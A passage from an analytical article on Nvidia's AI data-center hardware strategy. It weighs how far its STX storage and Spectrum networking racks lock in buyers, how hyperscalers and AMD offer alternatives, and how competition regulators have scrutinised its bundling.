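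Nvidia is also expanding into software and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open models. Together with the two racks, the purchase would give Nvidia a role in almost every step from publishing a model to storing its cache on a drive, though the deal is not directly connected to either rack.

### Reasons to doubt it

NVMe-oF and Ethernet are standards that Nvidia doesn't own. A flash enclosure from another company can answer requests from a BlueField-4 DPU, and a Spectrum-6 switch can forward packets from an AMD adapter. Nvidia calls its approach "vertically integrated, horizontally open", meaning that it designs the whole system together but lets customers connect other products through standard interfaces. As evidence, it cites its support for open network operating systems and for more than one RDMA transport. In practice, operators can run SONiC on the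 switches and MRC on the adapters.

Standards guarantee only that two products can communicate, and most buyers want more than that. An ordinary RoCE adapter works on a Spectrum-X network, but its traffic takes only fixed paths, where large flows can collide. Nvidia can therefore fully comply with the standards and still give its own combination of parts an advantage.

In October 2024 Nvidia also shared designs for important parts of its Blackwell GPU rack, including the trays, the cooling and the layout of the cable cartridges, with the Open Compute Project, an organization through which companies share data center designs. Other manufacturers can use them to build compatible racks and parts, which widens the choice of metalwork, pumps and cables and probably lowers their price. Nvidia doesn't give up much by sharing these designs, because they don't let anyone else make the chips, which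 are the most expensive parts of the rack and which Nvidia still sells.

Anyone may copy and change Dynamo and NIXL, so if Nvidia neglected support for rival storage products, their makers could add it themselves or maintain their own version of the software. They couldn't count on doing the same with DOCA Memos, because Nvidia hasn't promised to open its code. Operators who want to be able to switch storage without changing their serving software would do well to have that software reach Memos through NIXL.

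Partners keep their customers and can sell to them without STX. DDN launched an array and KV cache software of its own in June, three months after Nvidia named it as a partner. WEKA and MinIO also sell cache software that doesn't need STX. STX gives these companies one more way to sell software they already have, and if it fails, they lose some engineering work.

A context store is also unusually easy to replace because nobody needs to keep what is in it. Companies often stay with a storage supplier because moving years of files is slow and risky. At 2.2 drive writes per day, the cached data in the example POD's 18.4 petabytes of storage turns over about every 11 hours. An operator could connect a rival's store, send all new blocks there and switch off the old one a day later. At worst, the GPUs would have to recompute the cached data for some old conversations.

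This doesn't hold for permanent files, which Nvidia also wants its partners to store on STX. Documents and training data kept there are hard to move, as they are on other storage systems. But this is mostly because of the partner's software and file format, so it ties the customer to VAST or Dell at least as much as to Nvidia.

### What the largest buyers do

Companies that run their own very large data centers buy some of Nvidia's parts and replace others with their own. Amazon's Blackwell NVL72 systems use its Nitro cards for storage and security instead of Nvidia's BlueField DPU, and its Elastic Fabric Adapter for traffic between racks instead of Nvidia's ConnectX adapter. Amazon therefore buys Nvidia's GPUs and NVLink but avoids most of the parts that STX and Spectrum-X depend on.

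Google's adapters for Blackwell servers contain Nvidia's ConnectX chips but connect to a network that Google designed. Microsoft announced its own DPU in November 2024 but is still on Nvidia's list of first users for Spectrum-6. Meta said in October 2025 that it would run its own software on Nvidia's Spectrum switches and use them alongside switches based on other companies' chips.

OpenAI's MRC network is the clearest test of Nvidia's control because it mixes suppliers within one cluster. Nvidia helped develop MRC and sells adapters that support it, which suggests that it would rather supply part of such a network than none of it. Mixing suppliers weakens Nvidia's control over the switches, but the network still uses its adapters.

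The largest operators mostly build their own cache software. DeepSeek and Alibaba built their own context stores, and Anthropic and OpenAI achieved high cache hit rates before CMX was available, which fits Lockwood's prediction about the major labs. An operator could still run its own cache software on STX hardware. Nvidia would then sell the chips but not decide where the data goes.

AMD offers a way to avoid Nvidia altogether. Its Helios rack holds 72 AMD GPUs and AMD's own network adapters, in a rack format that Meta gave to the Open Compute Project. In October 2025 Oracle said it would install 50,000 of the GPUs, beginning in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI agreed to buy six gigawatts' worth of AMD GPUs over several years. These were plans, like those of the STX adopters. Oracle is also one of those adopters, which suggests that it values a choice of suppliers more than any one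 design.

AMD, Broadcom and the companies that build switches from Broadcom's chips each compete with one part of Nvidia's system. A buyer who combines their products has to make them work together, find the cause when they don't, and accept the delay this work adds. Hyperscalers employ people to do this work. For a smaller cloud company with borrowed money and customers waiting, a few months of delay could cost more than the extra it would pay for Nvidia's system.

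Nvidia therefore has the most control over smaller clouds and enterprises, and much less over the companies that buy the most. STX would change this only if one of the largest buyers adopted it. The Spectrum-6 switches have come closer to changing it, since Microsoft plans to use them, but a company that installs them in one building can still use Broadcom switches in the next.

### What competition authorities have done

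Nvidia entered the networking business by buying Mellanox, an Israeli maker of adapters and switches. China's market regulator approved the purchase in April 2020 on several conditions. Nvidia had to keep supplying the Chinese market on fair terms, had to let its GPUs and Mellanox's products work with those of rivals, and could not force customers to buy the two together.

The same regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 into whether Nvidia had broken those conditions. On 15 September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated China's antimonopoly law, without explaining how, and said it would investigate further. It imposed no penalty at that point. Nvidia said it complied with the law.

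A Chinese ban on bundling would now affect little of Nvidia's business. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter includes no Data Center computing revenue from China, and older GPUs shipped there made up less than 1% of Data Center revenue in the quarter to July. A large fine would still matter, and a finding that other authorities could use might matter too.

In the United States, *The Information* reported in August 2024 that the Justice Department was examining complaints about Nvidia, including one that it charged more for networking equipment when customers also bought AI chips from its rivals. After later reports, Nvidia said it had not received a subpoena. In December 2024 Reuters reported that the European Commission had asked companies whether Nvidia tied its GPUs to other products, including network equipment. Such questions are an early step and don't mean the Commission had found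 a violation. France's competition authority searched Nvidia's offices in 2023, but its inquiry concerned graphics cards and cloud computing more broadly.

All of these steps came before Nvidia announced STX and the SPX rack, so none examined either product. The complaint reported in the United States is about pricing, and outsiders can't check it because Nvidia negotiates its prices in private. A discount on switches for customers who buy only Nvidia GPUs would have the same effect as a surcharge for other customers.

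A technical tie is easier to observe. Nvidia sells its Spectrum-6 switches separately, and a customer can buy GPU racks without them or without an STX rack. The adapters are harder to avoid because the DPUs and SuperNICs come with the compute trays, adding up to 2,592 network devices in a POD. Amazon had the engineers and buying power to substitute its own adapters, so a regulator asking whether Nvidia ties networking to GPUs would learn more from what happens when a smaller customer asks for a compute tray without Nvidia's.
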